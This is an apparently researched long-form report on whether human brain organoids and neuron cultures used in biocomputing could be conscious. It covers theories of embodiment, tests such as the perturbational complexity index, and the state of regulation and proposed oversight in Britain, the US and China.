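Milinkovic and Aru's view is easier to apply to tissue. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, they think consciousness may require a biological style of computation. In this style, continuous and discrete processes mix, small scales can't be separated from large ones, and the need for energy shapes the computation. Neurons in a dish seem to compute much as neurons in a brain do, so a culture or an organoid might meet this condition without a body. Milinkovic and Aru don't claim that the condition is sufficient for consciousness, and they allow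 that non-biological hardware might also meet it.

Current tissue does not meet the life-based conditions that apply to a whole organism. According to the Dana Foundation's report on the Asilomar meeting, organoids have no sense organs or motor system unless researchers transplant the organoids. They also lack homeostasis, the regulation that keeps an animal's temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within safe limits.

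Evan Thompson co-wrote the 2023 paper with Jeziorski and seven others. They describe the view that consciousness requires a body and has to be part of an organism's self-regulation and its loops of sensing and moving. They cite earlier work by Thompson and Varela for this view but don't endorse it, and they say it is unknown whether a minimal form of awareness could exist without any sensory input or motor output. Christof Koch, whose integrated information theory doesn't require a body, was also a co-author, so the neutral wording may be a compromise and can't be read as Thompson's own view.

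Seth argues that the drive to stay alive extends from the whole animal down to the metabolism of each cell. The cells in a culture have this drive, but the culture has no body, and Seth's argument doesn't show that living cells alone are enough for consciousness. Since he thinks a body is probably very important, his theory seems to count against today's cultures being conscious, though less strongly than it counts against software being conscious.

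### What the game does for the tissue

There is good reason to deny that playing Pong is the kind of activity life-based theorists care about. For Thompson, behaviour is cognitive in the most basic sense when it follows "the norm of the system's own continued existence and flourishing". A bacterium swimming towards sugar follows such a norm. But nothing that keeps a culture alive depends on hitting the ball, since a culture that misses every ball gets the same fluid, at the same temperature, as one that never misses. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* makes a related distinction between goals that arise within an organism and goals that somebody else imposes.

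One could reply that hitting the ball is the experimenters' goal, but avoiding random pulses may be the tissue's own. A rat trained to press a lever to prevent a shock already dislikes shocks, even though the trainer chose the lever. Similarly, DishBrain's designers decided that a miss would bring random pulses, but the neurons may already have tended to avoid them.

The tissue could have such a norm in at least two ways. Neurons have a usual firing rate, and strong random pulses may push them away from it. A pattern of firing might also sustain itself by producing hits, which bring regular pulses that stabilise the synapses behind the pattern. Di Paolo and others have argued that habits can maintain themselves in a similar way, and can therefore have norms of their own, distinct from the survival of the body.

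This answer shows that the experimenters may not supply every norm in the experiment. It is weaker evidence that the culture has the kind of norm a bacterium has. Neurons correct their firing rates over hours or days, while the cultures learned within minutes. The cultures also seemed to start over in each session, so any habits they formed didn't sustain themselves for long.

Predictable input doesn't guarantee safety, either. An animal that lay still in a dark burrow would receive very predictable input until it starved. A defender of the free energy principle can reply that hunger is a surprising state for an animal that normally eats. But this reply works only for something that can sense its hunger, and the game gives a culture no information about its food. Thompson also points out that living things and their surroundings keep changing, so an organism doesn't have to keep returning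 to familiar states to survive.

Researchers could test whether the tissue itself avoids noise by reversing the rule, so that hits bring noise and misses bring regular pulses. If it does avoid noise, the cultures should learn to miss. Researchers could also give some cultures random pulses for weeks and others regular ones, and count how many cells die in each group. If noise did lasting damage, avoiding it would help the cultures stay alive.

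Even a positive result would leave what Thompson calls a gap between responding to something as bad and feeling bad. He considers an argument that all life is sentient. It holds that living things regulate themselves by treating some conditions as good for them and others as bad, that this involves attraction and repulsion, and that attraction and repulsion involve feeling. Thompson thinks a plausible case can be made for this, but that the last step needs more support, because a cell might move away from a poison without feeling anything. He also finds the case for restricting sentience to animals inconclusive. A culture with a norm of its own would therefore be in roughly the same position as a bacterium, which might feel something but hasn't been shown to.

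### Patients who depend on machines

Depending on pumps and technicians doesn't by itself show that a culture isn't conscious, because patients in intensive care depend on them too. Some patients are awake while one machine adds oxygen to their blood, another does the work of their kidneys, and a drip feeds them. Few people would think that each added machine makes a patient less conscious.

Unlike the culture in a CL1, the patient still regulates a body. The brainstem adjusts the heart rate, the pancreas releases insulin, wounds heal, and signals about the body's condition reach the brain. The machines perform only some of the body's functions. In a CL1, each cell maintains itself, but the machine performs nearly all the functions that keep the culture as a whole alive.

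Suppose doctors could replace a patient's bodily functions one at a time, until machines did everything needed to keep the brain alive. If the patient stayed conscious throughout, consciousness couldn't require the brain to regulate a body at every moment. A life-based theorist might reply that the brain would still be trying to regulate a body, by predicting a heartbeat it no longer had. That reply wouldn't apply to a brain organoid, which has never had a heartbeat to predict. The theorist might instead say that the patient would lose consciousness when the last bodily signal stopped, but nobody has been able to test this.

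Seth hasn't always held that stricter view. In 2020, he and his co-authors treated a brain kept alive outside the skull as a possible island of awareness. Croxford and Bayne can also accept that the patient stays conscious, because their constraint requires only that a brain once had a body.

Much of this disagreement is about what a body does for experience. Jeziorski and colleagues distinguish the physical basis of consciousness from the background conditions it requires, such as a beating heart. If the whole body is a background condition, a pump can replace it, and a culture's dependence on life support doesn't count against the culture being conscious. Seth, however, thinks regulating the body is part of what produces experience. If he is right, a culture lacks something experience needs when a pump does the regulating for it.

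A brain-dead patient on a ventilator is the reverse of an organoid, with a living body but no working brain. The patient's body can heal wounds and fight infections, so it meets several of the conditions in the table, yet experts agree that the patient isn't sentient. A theory that requires both a living body and working neural tissue would count neither the patient nor the organoid as conscious.

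### Whether a simulated world can replace a body

A culture in a closed loop has something that might stand in for a body, such as a paddle or a simulated animal that moves when the neurons fire. Whether this is enough depends on why a critic thinks bodies matter.

If a body matters because its signals shape the growing brain, simulated signals could in principle do the same. A pulse from a computer should affect a neuron in the same way as an identical pulse from an eye. Croxford and Bayne write that neural states can support consciousness only if they have had to adapt to regulating a body or to tracking what happens in its environment. A culture that spent long enough in a rich enough simulated world might meet the second alternative, though Croxford and Bayne don't say whether it would.

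The simulated worlds used with neuron cultures so far are much too simple to replace a body. Pong and the search for food gave the neurons a few kinds of signal in short sessions, whereas a baby receives signals from its skin, muscles, gut and ears all day.

If a body matters because the organism has to keep it alive, a simulated body isn't enough, because the neurons can still be fed when the simulated animal starves. Seth makes a similar point about computer models when he says that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. According to *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, virtual bodies should be sufficient if computation is sufficient for consciousness, but a real body may be necessary if the material matters. Seth doesn't discuss the mixed case of living neurons with a virtual body. The most natural way to extend his theory is to require a connection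 between the simulated animal's needs and the neurons' metabolism, which current devices lack.

Like the culture, a person playing a video game isn't in danger, yet the person certainly has experiences. But the player's brain is regulating a real body during the game, and the culture has no body to regulate, so the example doesn't support the case that the culture is conscious.

A dreaming brain is less cut off from its body than it appears to be, so dreams may not show that an unreal world is enough for consciousness. Jeziorski and colleagues note that dreamers often incorporate outside sensations into their dreams, and that dream images are linked to twitching muscles and to the sense of balance.

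Engineers sometimes use "embodiment" in a weaker sense. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) uses it for systems whose computing power comes from the interaction between their physical structure and their processing. In this sense, an organoid is embodied even when alone in a dish. An engineer who calls organoids embodied may therefore still agree with Croxford and Bayne that organoids have never had a body.

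### Organoids inside living animals

Some experiments give organoids parts of a body. Organoids can respond to light and make a mouse's muscle contract, as Lavazza notes in *‘Consciousnessoids’* (2021). These are simple forms of sensing and acting, but neither helps the tissue survive. The organoid doesn't use the light to find food, and the muscle doesn't move the organoid anywhere.

Transplanting human neural tissue into animals goes much further. The Dana Foundation's report describes tissue that survived for years in animals' brains, mostly in rodents. The host's blood vessels can support larger pieces of tissue than a dish can. The human neurons formed connections with the host's neurons and received signals from them, and in some experiments they responded when researchers stimulated the animal's senses. The tissue can also influence the animal's behaviour.

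The tissue is now part of an animal that meets every condition in the table. The animal was probably conscious already, so this doesn't make the transplant a new subject. The human neurons may change what the animal experiences without having any experience of their own, much as a patch of a person's visual cortex contributes to what the person sees.

If a surgeon later removed the transplant and kept it alive in a dish, it would have a history of being in a body, which might satisfy Croxford and Bayne's embodiment constraint. But it would no longer help to keep an organism alive, so it would not meet the requirement of a theory that demands present self-regulation. Both objections to organoid consciousness apply to tissue that has never left the dish, but the embodiment objection might not apply to the removed transplant.

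### What would change the answer

Laboratories are already trying to add blood vessels to organoids, but vessels alone would only improve the delivery of oxygen and sugar. In a living brain, active neurons cause nearby vessels to widen, so the tissue adjusts its own supply. An organoid that controlled its blood flow in this way would start to regulate its survival as a tissue, not only cell by cell.

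Signals from a body would matter more for Seth's theory. Researchers have grown organoids that resemble the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature, and the pituitary gland, which releases hormones. In a dish, these organoids have no body to control, but researchers might join them to gut and heart tissue in the same fluid. If the neural tissue learned to keep the fluid's sugar level steady, it would be predicting and controlling a condition it needs to survive. Kosik expects questions about consciousness to arise as organoids fuse with other organ systems and interact with the outside world.

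Nutrients that depended on behaviour would answer the objection that a game score makes no difference to the tissue. If R is the tissue's reserve of nutrients, the reserve changes at this rate:

dR/dt = S + c × h − U

Here S is the steady supply from the pump, h is the number of hits a minute, c is the extra nutrient each hit brings, and U is the amount the tissue uses each minute. In today's devices c is zero and S is large enough to cover U, so the culture survives however it plays. Suppose instead that the tissue uses 10 units a minute, the pump supplies 8, and each hit brings 1. The culture would then have to average at least two hits a minute to avoid slowly starving.

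A culture that could starve would be adaptive only if it also detected that its reserve was falling and played better as a result. Some neurons have channels that open when energy runs low, which makes them fire less, so an underfed culture's activity would probably change. But firing less might make it play worse. If underfed cultures played better than well-fed ones, and did so before their cells began to die, they would come much closer to meeting Di Paolo's condition.

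An animal doesn't choose what counts as food or where to find it. A critic could still object that the experimenters had chosen the link between hits and food, but it isn't clear why the origin of the link should matter.

This experiment would make the tissue's food supply depend on how well it plays, so the tissue would have something to lose. That would weaken one of the main reasons for dismissing organoid consciousness. A company that only wants a useful processor can avoid this problem by feeding every culture the same amount regardless of performance.

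## Whether consciousness in a dish could be detected

An organoid could meet every condition a theorist lists for consciousness and still feel nothing, so researchers would like a more direct test. Doctors have tests of consciousness for patients who can't speak or move, but an organoid is much harder to test.

### No speech, no behaviour and no past

The easiest way to find out whether an adult is conscious is to ask. People rely on behaviour to judge whether babies and animals are conscious, and doctors look for signs in the brains of unresponsive patients. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) lists seven proposed tests. In one, a doctor asks a patient to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home while a machine records their brain activity. If the activity resembles that of healthy people following the same instruction, the patient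 has probably heard and understood it. In another, doctors play the patient part of a film and look for the brain activity of someone following the plot. A third measures whether the patient sniffs differently at pleasant and unpleasant smells.

An organoid has no ears, nose or language, so it would fail any consciousness test that requires them, whether or not it has experiences.

A culture in a closed loop has outputs, but the experimenters decide what those outputs mean. The DishBrain team, for example, could have connected the neurons that moved the paddle to a loudspeaker that played "I'm in pain", but the message would not have been evidence of pain.

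Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids*, point out another difference between organoids and brain-injured patients. The patients used to talk and act, so we know their brains could once support consciousness, but an organoid has no such history. Owen and colleagues find it hard to imagine what evidence there could be besides the tissue's anatomy and activity.

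Even an organoid's neural activity is hard to observe. In UCSB's *What the Tiny Cluster of Brain Cells in My Lab Are Telling Me*, Kosik describes placing an organoid on more than 26,000 electrodes, which pick up signals from only a few hundred of its nearly one million neurons.

### Waves like a premature baby's

Much of the debate about organoid consciousness goes back to August 2019, when Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported coordinated electrical waves in cortical organoids. They had recorded the organoids' activity on multi-electrode arrays for about ten months, during which it grew stronger. At first, many neurons fired together in regular bursts, and the pattern later became more irregular. The waves depended on the brain's main excitatory and inhibitory signalling chemicals, so they came from working synapses.

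The team compared the organoids with 39 premature babies aged 24 to 38 weeks, counted from the start of pregnancy. Electroencephalograms (EEGs) recorded the babies' brain waves through the scalp. These recordings can't be compared directly with signals from electrodes touching tissue, so the team used summary features, such as how often bursts occurred and how long the quiet gaps between them lasted. They trained a statistical model to estimate a baby's age from these features, and the model could then predict an organoid's age from the same features.

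Scientific American's *Can Lab-Grown Brains Become Conscious?* reports that the waves continued for months until the team ended the experiment. The article calls such coordinated activity one of the properties of a conscious brain. That is true, but epileptic seizures and deep sleep also produce highly coordinated activity. Long silences between bursts are normal in very premature babies but a sign of coma or deep anaesthesia in an adult.

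The model's success is also weak evidence of experience because the model estimated age. A model that learns to estimate children's ages from their heights could probably rank young trees by age too, since trees also get taller. The organoid result likewise shows that some features of electrical activity change in a similar order in a dish and in a baby, which helps biologists judge whether organoids are good models of development.

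It isn't clear that the premature babies were conscious. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, 75% of respondents thought newborns are typically conscious, but they disagreed about when consciousness begins. The largest group, 44%, chose the period after 24 weeks of gestation, while 29% chose birth or later. So many of these respondents would not be convinced that an organoid was conscious even if its activity matched a premature baby's in every respect.

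Muotri told Freethink that he didn't want people to think his laboratory was making brains that could think and talk. Others have been less careful. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a review of monitoring technology, says that synchrony, oscillations and entropy provide measures of "proto-conscious states". All three are measures of electrical activity, and researchers would have to show separately that they have anything to do with consciousness.

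### How the perturbational complexity index works

The most promising test for tissue that can't respond to questions is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Marcello Massimini's group in Milan developed for patients. Researchers stimulate the brain and measure how complex its response is, so patients don't have to do anything or even be able to hear.

1. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse that makes neurons in one patch of cortex fire.
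2. An EEG records the response all over the head for about a third of a second. The researchers repeat this a few hundred times and average the results, which removes activity that the pulse didn't cause.
3. Software divides the response into a grid, with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. It enters a 1 wherever the response is clearly stronger than the background and a 0 everywhere else.
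4. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid.
5. The software adjusts this count for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s.

The formula is

PCI = c × log₂(L) / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H is the entropy of the entries, calculated from the proportion of 1s with the same formula that the DishBrain team used.

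Suppose the grid had only 16 entries. The algorithm starts a new piece each time it completes a sequence that hasn't appeared before. It cuts 1111111100000000 into three pieces (1, 11111110 and 0000000) and 1001101000101110 into seven (1, 0, 01, 101, 000, 1011 and 10). Both grids contain eight 1s, so L and H are the same, but the second scores more than twice as high.

A brain gets a low score if the pulse affects only the tissue near the coil, because the grid is then mostly zeros and compresses well. It also gets a low score if the pulse makes activity rise and fall together across the whole cortex, because the rows are then nearly identical and the grid still compresses well. A high score requires activity that spreads widely and varies from place to place. Massimini and others think conscious brains have this combination because an experience is both unified and detailed.

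In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues in Massimini's group tested the index on 150 people who could report, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. Some were awake, and others were asleep or under anaesthesia. People who reported dreams on waking, or vivid experiences under ketamine, counted as conscious even though they had been unresponsive. A threshold of 0.31 separated all the conscious cases from the unconscious ones.

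The team then measured patients with severe brain injuries. Of 38 patients who showed slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the threshold. So did nine of 43 patients who showed no signs. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the test may have been wrong about them.

### Why 0.31 means little for an organoid

Researchers could adapt the index to an organoid by delivering the pulse with an electrode and recording the response with a multi-electrode array. But the score depends on the equipment as well as the tissue, so the same organoid might score differently with eight electrodes than with a thousand. The human threshold of 0.31 comes from a magnetic pulse and sensors spread over a whole head, and nobody could say which of the organoid's scores to compare with it.

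Repeating the pulse may also be a problem. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) describes "repeated-stimulation depression". If the response weakens with each pulse, an average over hundreds of pulses could hide much of it.

A bigger difficulty is that an organoid cannot report any experiences. The threshold was useful in people because they could be woken and asked whether they had been dreaming. Without such reports, there is no obvious way to find an organoid's threshold.

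One way round this is to look for changes within the same piece of tissue. In 2018, a group that included Massimini and Maria Sanchez-Vives used a version of the index on slices of ferret cortex. Left alone, the slices produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. When the researchers added chemicals that are plentiful in a waking brain, the slow waves weakened and the responses became more complex. The index can therefore detect a shift towards wake-like activity in a dish. But few people think the chemicals made the slices conscious, so a rising score is not enough to show that tissue is conscious.

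If a drug that makes people unconscious also lowered an organoid's score, that might suggest the organoid had been conscious. But researchers could easily misread the results of such a test, because immature neurons can react to drugs in unexpected ways. The anaesthetic propofol, for example, strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens adult neurons but can excite young ones. *Anesthetic-induced neurodevelopmental changes with region-specific responses to propofol in forebrain organoids* found that cortical organoids treated with propofol became more active.

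### One organoid, two verdicts

Researchers could instead use a theory of consciousness to decide what to look for, though Croxford and Bayne object to relying on a single theory. Owen and colleagues examine what three theories imply for organoids. The two best known of these, integrated information theory and global workspace theory, can imply different conclusions about the same tissue.

Suppose an organoid had a million cortical neurons arranged in a fairly regular grid. Each neuron would have two-way connections with its neighbours, but the organoid would have no long fibres or specialised regions. When a researcher stimulated one edge, activity would spread inwards and gradually fade.

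A defender of integrated information theory would want to know the organoid's phi, which measures how strongly its parts affect one another as a whole. Two-way connections between neighbours tend to raise phi, and defenders of the theory have argued that grid-like networks in the cortex underlie our experience of space. They might therefore take this organoid seriously as a conscious system. They could do so even when it was silent, because phi depends on what the neurons could do as well as what they are doing.

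Nobody could calculate phi exactly, because the calculation compares the whole system with its parts, and there are too many ways to divide it. A system of n parts can be cut in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 524,287 for 20 neurons and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. An experimenter would have to use a rough substitute, such as a version of PCI, on which a silent organoid with a high phi might score low.

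Global workspace theory would lead to a different conclusion, because it requires information to be shared widely across the brain. According to *Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?*, a network of long-range neurons does this. The sign of this sharing is "ignition", in which the brain's response to a strengthening stimulus stays small at first, then suddenly becomes large, widespread and lasting. The imaginary organoid has no specialised parts to share information, and its response fades with distance, so a workspace theorist would conclude that it isn't conscious.

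A burst of activity is easy to mistake for ignition. Many neural cultures produce bursts in which nearly all the neurons fire, and a single pulse can set one off. These bursts are sudden and widespread, but they may be much the same whatever caused them. *Beyond mimicry*, which discusses workspace tests for artificial systems, says that such tests must show that information is available across the system and isn't merely passing through a series of stages. To check whether a burst in an organoid spreads information as well as activity, a researcher could stimulate one of several places at random and see whether recordings from distant regions reveal which place it was.

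The third theory, the temporal circuit hypothesis, adds a requirement for a self. On this view, a conscious brain keeps switching between a network for inner thoughts and one for the surroundings, and a region called the anterior insula regulates the switching. People under anaesthesia enter both networks less often. The imaginary organoid has neither network, though Owen and colleagues allow that other structures might do the same jobs. They think establishing whether an organoid contains a subject would be even harder, since plants and kidney organoids are alive without having a self.

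Experiments haven't yet shown which theory to trust. Bernstein Network's *Rethinking consciousness* describes a large study, published in *Nature* in 2025, that tested integrated information theory against workspace theory and challenged core assumptions of both. Researchers recorded people's brain activity as they looked at images. The recordings didn't show the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory had predicted, and they mostly lacked the ignition that workspace theory had predicted when an image disappeared. Scientific American called the result "effectively a draw". *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the two theories in mice and nonhuman primates.

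Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen are losing patience with the grand theories, which they think haven't proved useful enough. The philosopher Matthew Owen, who led the organoid paper, and his colleagues acknowledge that even a theory that is right about people might not apply to organoids.

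### How to validate a test

Bayne and colleagues suggest trying tests for consciousness first on healthy adults in altered states such as sleep and sedation, since people can often report their experiences afterwards. Researchers would then move on to unresponsive patients, babies and fetuses, then to animals, and only then to organoids and AI. They hope that tests which agree with one another at one stage can be trusted a little further at the next. Organoids come near the end, so a good test for them may be a long way off.

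At every stage, researchers would need to know a test's sensitivity, which is the proportion of conscious systems that pass it, and its specificity, which is the proportion of unconscious systems that fail it. The tennis test seems to have high specificity in people, because it is hard to see how someone could follow the instruction without being conscious. Its sensitivity is much lower. In a 2024 study led by Yelena Bodien, 112 patients could visibly follow commands at the bedside, but only 43 passed brain-recording versions of the test.

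Both figures can change with the population. Bayne and colleagues note that following commands may be good evidence of consciousness in a person but not in some AI systems. The effect on an organoid's result could be large, because

odds after passing = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives an organoid a one in 1,000 chance of being conscious, and it passes a test that 95% of conscious organoids and 5% of unconscious ones would pass. The chance rises to about one in 54. If half of all unconscious organoids would pass, it rises only to about one in 530. Nobody can currently tell how often unconscious organoids would pass such a test.

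A test also needs construct validity, meaning that it measures consciousness and not something that usually accompanies it. In 2026, Neuroscience News reported on a paper arguing that several standard experiments lack it. In visual masking, for example, a word appears for a few hundredths of a second before a pattern covers it. People sometimes see the word, and researchers look for brain activity that occurs only when they do. But the mask also disrupts the brain's processing of the word. People who see the word can also remember it, think about it and say it aloud, so the extra activity might reflect any of these. The paper raises the same objection to binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image, and to experiments with barely detectable stimuli.

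This criticism matters for organoids because a sign discovered through masking, such as ignition, might show only that the tissue had processed a signal thoroughly. It seems less damaging to PCI, because dreaming people score high even though they process little information from their surroundings. But their brains still process a great deal internally, so PCI doesn't completely separate experience from processing either.

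In November 2026, Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France published a framework for testing organoids for consciousness in a special issue of *Neuron*. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that Melloni doesn't think organoids are conscious now, but can imagine that they might be in future because the technology is advancing so fast. She wants scientists to work out the tests before they need them. Weiler's article doesn't describe the individual experiments. Dehaene is one of the main developers of workspace theory, so people who reject that theory will want to know how far the tests depend on it.

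If researchers choose their tests before seeing the recordings, they can say in advance which results would count against consciousness. If they choose afterwards, they can pick whichever tests support the view they already hold. Using several tests that rest on different assumptions would also help. *Brain organoids and brain disease organoids model* (2026) reports that China's 2025 guidelines already require this kind of cross-checking.

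### Which results should change people's minds

No result obtainable today could settle the question, but some would be much better evidence than others. The judgements in the table assume that the tissue is otherwise like current organoids.

| Result | Effect on confidence that the organoid is conscious | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its waves resemble a premature baby's | Very small rise | The resemblance may reflect only maturation |
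| It gets a high complexity score | Small rise | Slices of cortex can also produce complex responses |
| Distant regions reveal which place a researcher stimulated | Small rise, or more for a workspace theorist | The tissue shares information, but so do computers |
| Its complexity rises and falls in a sleep-wake cycle driven by its own midbrain | Large rise | The same link between arousal and complexity exists in people |
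| Spinal cord organoids get the same score | Cancels most of the rise from that score | Hardly anyone thinks a spinal cord is conscious by itself |
| Responses stay local or uniform in a mature organoid, even after researchers add wake-promoting chemicals | Fall | Unconscious human brains respond in this way |

The sleep-wake result would be more convincing if researchers compared two batches of assembloids that differed only in whether they contained a midbrain. If complexity rose and fell only in the batch with a midbrain, and several anaesthetics that work in different ways all reduced it, then ageing of the tissue or a general increase in firing would no longer be a good explanation. A sceptic could still object that the tissue had never had a body, but would have to explain why it behaved so much like a brain falling asleep and waking up.

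The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it might seem. If an organoid had experiences, they might be so simple that they produced little complexity, and a test tuned on human adults would miss them. Defenders of integrated information theory would also say that quiet tissue can be conscious. A failed test should most reassure people who already think consciousness requires the kind of activity found in an awake human brain.

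Companies that link many units would need to test the whole system as well as each unit. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun told The New York Times (2025) that he worried that large arrays of organoids built for computing might spontaneously gain some features of the human brain. A researcher could stimulate the neurons in one unit and look for a complex response in the others. However, if ordinary software carries the signals between units, it could produce some of the complexity. Replacing the neurons in some units with recordings of earlier activity would show how much of the response depended on living tissue.

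## What oversight exists and what has been proposed

No law in Britain, Germany or the United States requires a company to check whether neural tissue might be conscious before selling it. The existing rules come from older fields and protect cell donors, embryos that supply some stem cells, and laboratory animals. They do not protect a culture of human neurons grown from a blood sample, mostly because the people who wrote them had no reason to expect one.

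### Committees and guidelines for university research

In the US, up to three committees may review a university project on brain organoids. An institutional review board checks research on human subjects, including how donors give consent. Some universities also have a stem cell research oversight committee. If the researchers want to put an organoid into an animal, an animal care committee reviews the animal's welfare.

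These committees judge one proposal at a time, as the Dana Foundation's report on the Asilomar meeting notes. None tracks how complex organoids are becoming across hundreds of laboratories. One working group at the meeting observed that nobody knows how much of this research is being done, because no central record exists.

British law covers only the early stages of turning human cells into neural tissue, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, published in May 2026. The Human Tissue Act 2004 governs the removal and storage of a donor's skin or blood cells, but it excludes material created outside the body, so it stops applying once a laboratory has turned the cells into a stem-cell line. The law on embryo research similarly stops applying once researchers have derived stem cells from the embryo. A national stem cell bank reviews projects that use embryonic lines,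 but it has no authority over reprogrammed adult cells like those in a CL1. The UK's Health Research Authority says organoid research is within its remit if the research involves people or their tissue (HRA, 2026).

The most influential guidelines, from the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, are voluntary. They sort research by how much review it needs, from reporting only to prohibition. The current version (1.2, from 2025), as quoted by the Nuffield Council, says there is no evidence of "issues of concern" such as consciousness or pain perception in organoids. It advises researchers to stay alert to ethical issues as they let organoids mature for longer or join several together. According to the Dana Foundation's report, researchers who keep organoids in a dish need only report the work, however complex the tissue becomes.

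University committees use these guidelines, some funders require compliance, and journals check for it. A scientist who ignored them could lose a grant or a publication, but a company that needs neither could ignore them with few consequences.

China has the only national guidelines written specifically for organoids, issued in April 2025. They require specialised ethics committees and monitoring of the tissue's electrical activity for signs of consciousness. Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, report that the guidelines also cap complexity, but the Nuffield Council found no numerical thresholds, without which a cap gives researchers little help in deciding when to stop. Both accounts relied on the same English-language commentary.

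### Why animal law stops at the dish

British law on animal experiments covers living vertebrates other than humans, and cephalopods such as octopuses, so it doesn't cover human organoids. It doesn't cover the mouse organoids that balanced a pole either, because it protects living animals and not tissue grown from their cells. A British researcher would need a licence to put electrodes in a mouse's brain, but not to stimulate a mouse organoid in a dish.

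If researchers transplant an organoid into an animal, animal law applies again, but it protects the host. Review committees normally judge how much a procedure would hurt an animal by what they know of its species' capacities. If human tissue changed what a rat could feel, that standard might be wrong. Some participants at Asilomar therefore wanted broader review of certain transplants, including whether monkeys and other primates need special protection. The British government's guidance on human material in animals dates from 2016 and builds on a 2011 report that doesn't mention organoids.

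Parliament can extend protection to new kinds of creature, as it did in 2022 when it recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient after Birch and his colleagues had assessed the evidence against eight criteria. Birch and Heather Browning had already suggested bringing organoids under the law on animal research. But some of the eight criteria concern behaviour, which organoids don't have, so assessing them would require different criteria.

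### Which rules apply to a company

Ordinary laws on workplace safety, biological waste and electrical goods presumably apply to a company that sells or rents neurons. But those laws protect people, and very little protects the tissue for its own sake.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that private companies, which may have no established ethics review, are doing more and more organoid research. In the US, the main restrictions on embryonic stem cells are conditions of federal funding, and organoids made from reprogrammed cells are largely unregulated at the federal level. Germany's strict stem-cell laws cover embryonic cells, so they don't apply to a company that uses reprogrammed cells. The council also looked at China, but not at Australia, Singapore or Switzerland, where Cortical Labs and FinalSpark keep their neurons.

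Renting organoids makes it harder to know who is responsible. A university team may have to satisfy its own ethics committee, while a private customer may not have one. FinalSpark doesn't require users to disclose how they intend to use its organoids, so even the company may not know what an experiment is for.

Patent law is one of the few areas where British officials could consider the morality of the product itself, because they can refuse a patent if commercial use of the invention would be contrary to public policy or morality. They refuse patents on inventions that require the destruction of human embryos, but allow them on material from reprogrammed cells. Refusing a patent wouldn't stop a company from selling its processor, and might make it easier for competitors to copy the device.

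As a result, a university that kept ten organoids to study a disease could face more ethical review than a company that rented out a thousand.

### Who would act under each proposal

In a report published in April 2021, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, considered whether organoids might acquire aspects of consciousness or feel pain as they grew more complex. The committee thought this extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future and saw no need for special rules on tissue in a dish, but it wanted others to revisit the question regularly. The Academies write such reports only when somebody pays for them, so they may never return to the subject themselves.

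Two years later, the founders of the organoid intelligence programme proposed an "embedded ethics" approach. Ethicists and members of the public would work with the scientists from the start, identify problems as they arose and help change the research in response. They might notice a problem years before an outside committee did, but they would have no power to stop a project and might depend on it for their salaries.

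The Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group, which met in Singapore in November 2024, made eight recommendations, set out by Ishida and colleagues. The group asks researchers, regulators and ethicists to base rules on evidence, plan for sentience before it appears, improve consent and avoid hype. Its most demanding idea is proportionality, under which researchers would need stronger reasons to continue as evidence of sentience grew stronger. They would have to show that the aim was important, the method suited it, no better option existed, and the experiment did no more than the aim required.

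The Nuffield Council decided that legislation would be premature and made nine recommendations, mostly for voluntary action. It wants British tissue banks, regulators, funders and journal editors to write shared guidance for both universities and companies. It also asks every research institution, including commercial ones, to keep a log of its organoid projects. According to the British Neuroscience Association, participants at a follow-up meeting in July 2026 agreed to set up an alliance, coordinated by the council, to write the guidance (BNA, 2026).

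The Asilomar participants had a larger, international system in mind. They agreed on what it should do:

- monitor publications, conferences and funding for signs of new capabilities;
- bring scientists, ethicists, patients and policymakers together regularly;
- write practical guidance on review, consent, animal welfare and communication;
- advise and train the local committees that review experiments;
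- find out what the public thinks and involve people in decisions.

They didn't settle who would run it. A new organisation would lack money and a reputation, while existing ones such as the World Health Organization might not give organoids sustained attention. They also left open whom the body would answer to, how often it would meet, and how scientists from poorer countries would take part. Most working groups preferred guidance to binding rules but didn't work out why anyone would follow it. The report proposes two to three years of work to draft guidelines, set up monitoring and design the organisation, so a permanent system is unlikely before late 2028.

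### What would trigger a review

To identify which changes monitoring should look for, some Asilomar participants suggested comparing organoids with simple animals that show signs of sentience. They also suggested tracking sustained electrical oscillations, responses to stimuli, signs that the tissue represents its own internal states, and other specific capabilities. Theorists would try to explain which kinds of neural organisation matter morally. The results would help decide which combinations of size, complexity and function should trigger a full ethical review instead of a simple report, though the participants didn't set any numerical thresholds.

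The Nuffield Council's list is more concrete. It includes tissue as complex as that of a protected animal, connections that let the tissue interact with the outside world, including through a computer, and experiments with certain purposes, such as reproducing responses to pain. These features would call for closer examination of the research but would not require it to stop. Ishida and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to organoids that reproduce the brain's reward pathways and being especially cautious about linking organoids to computers.

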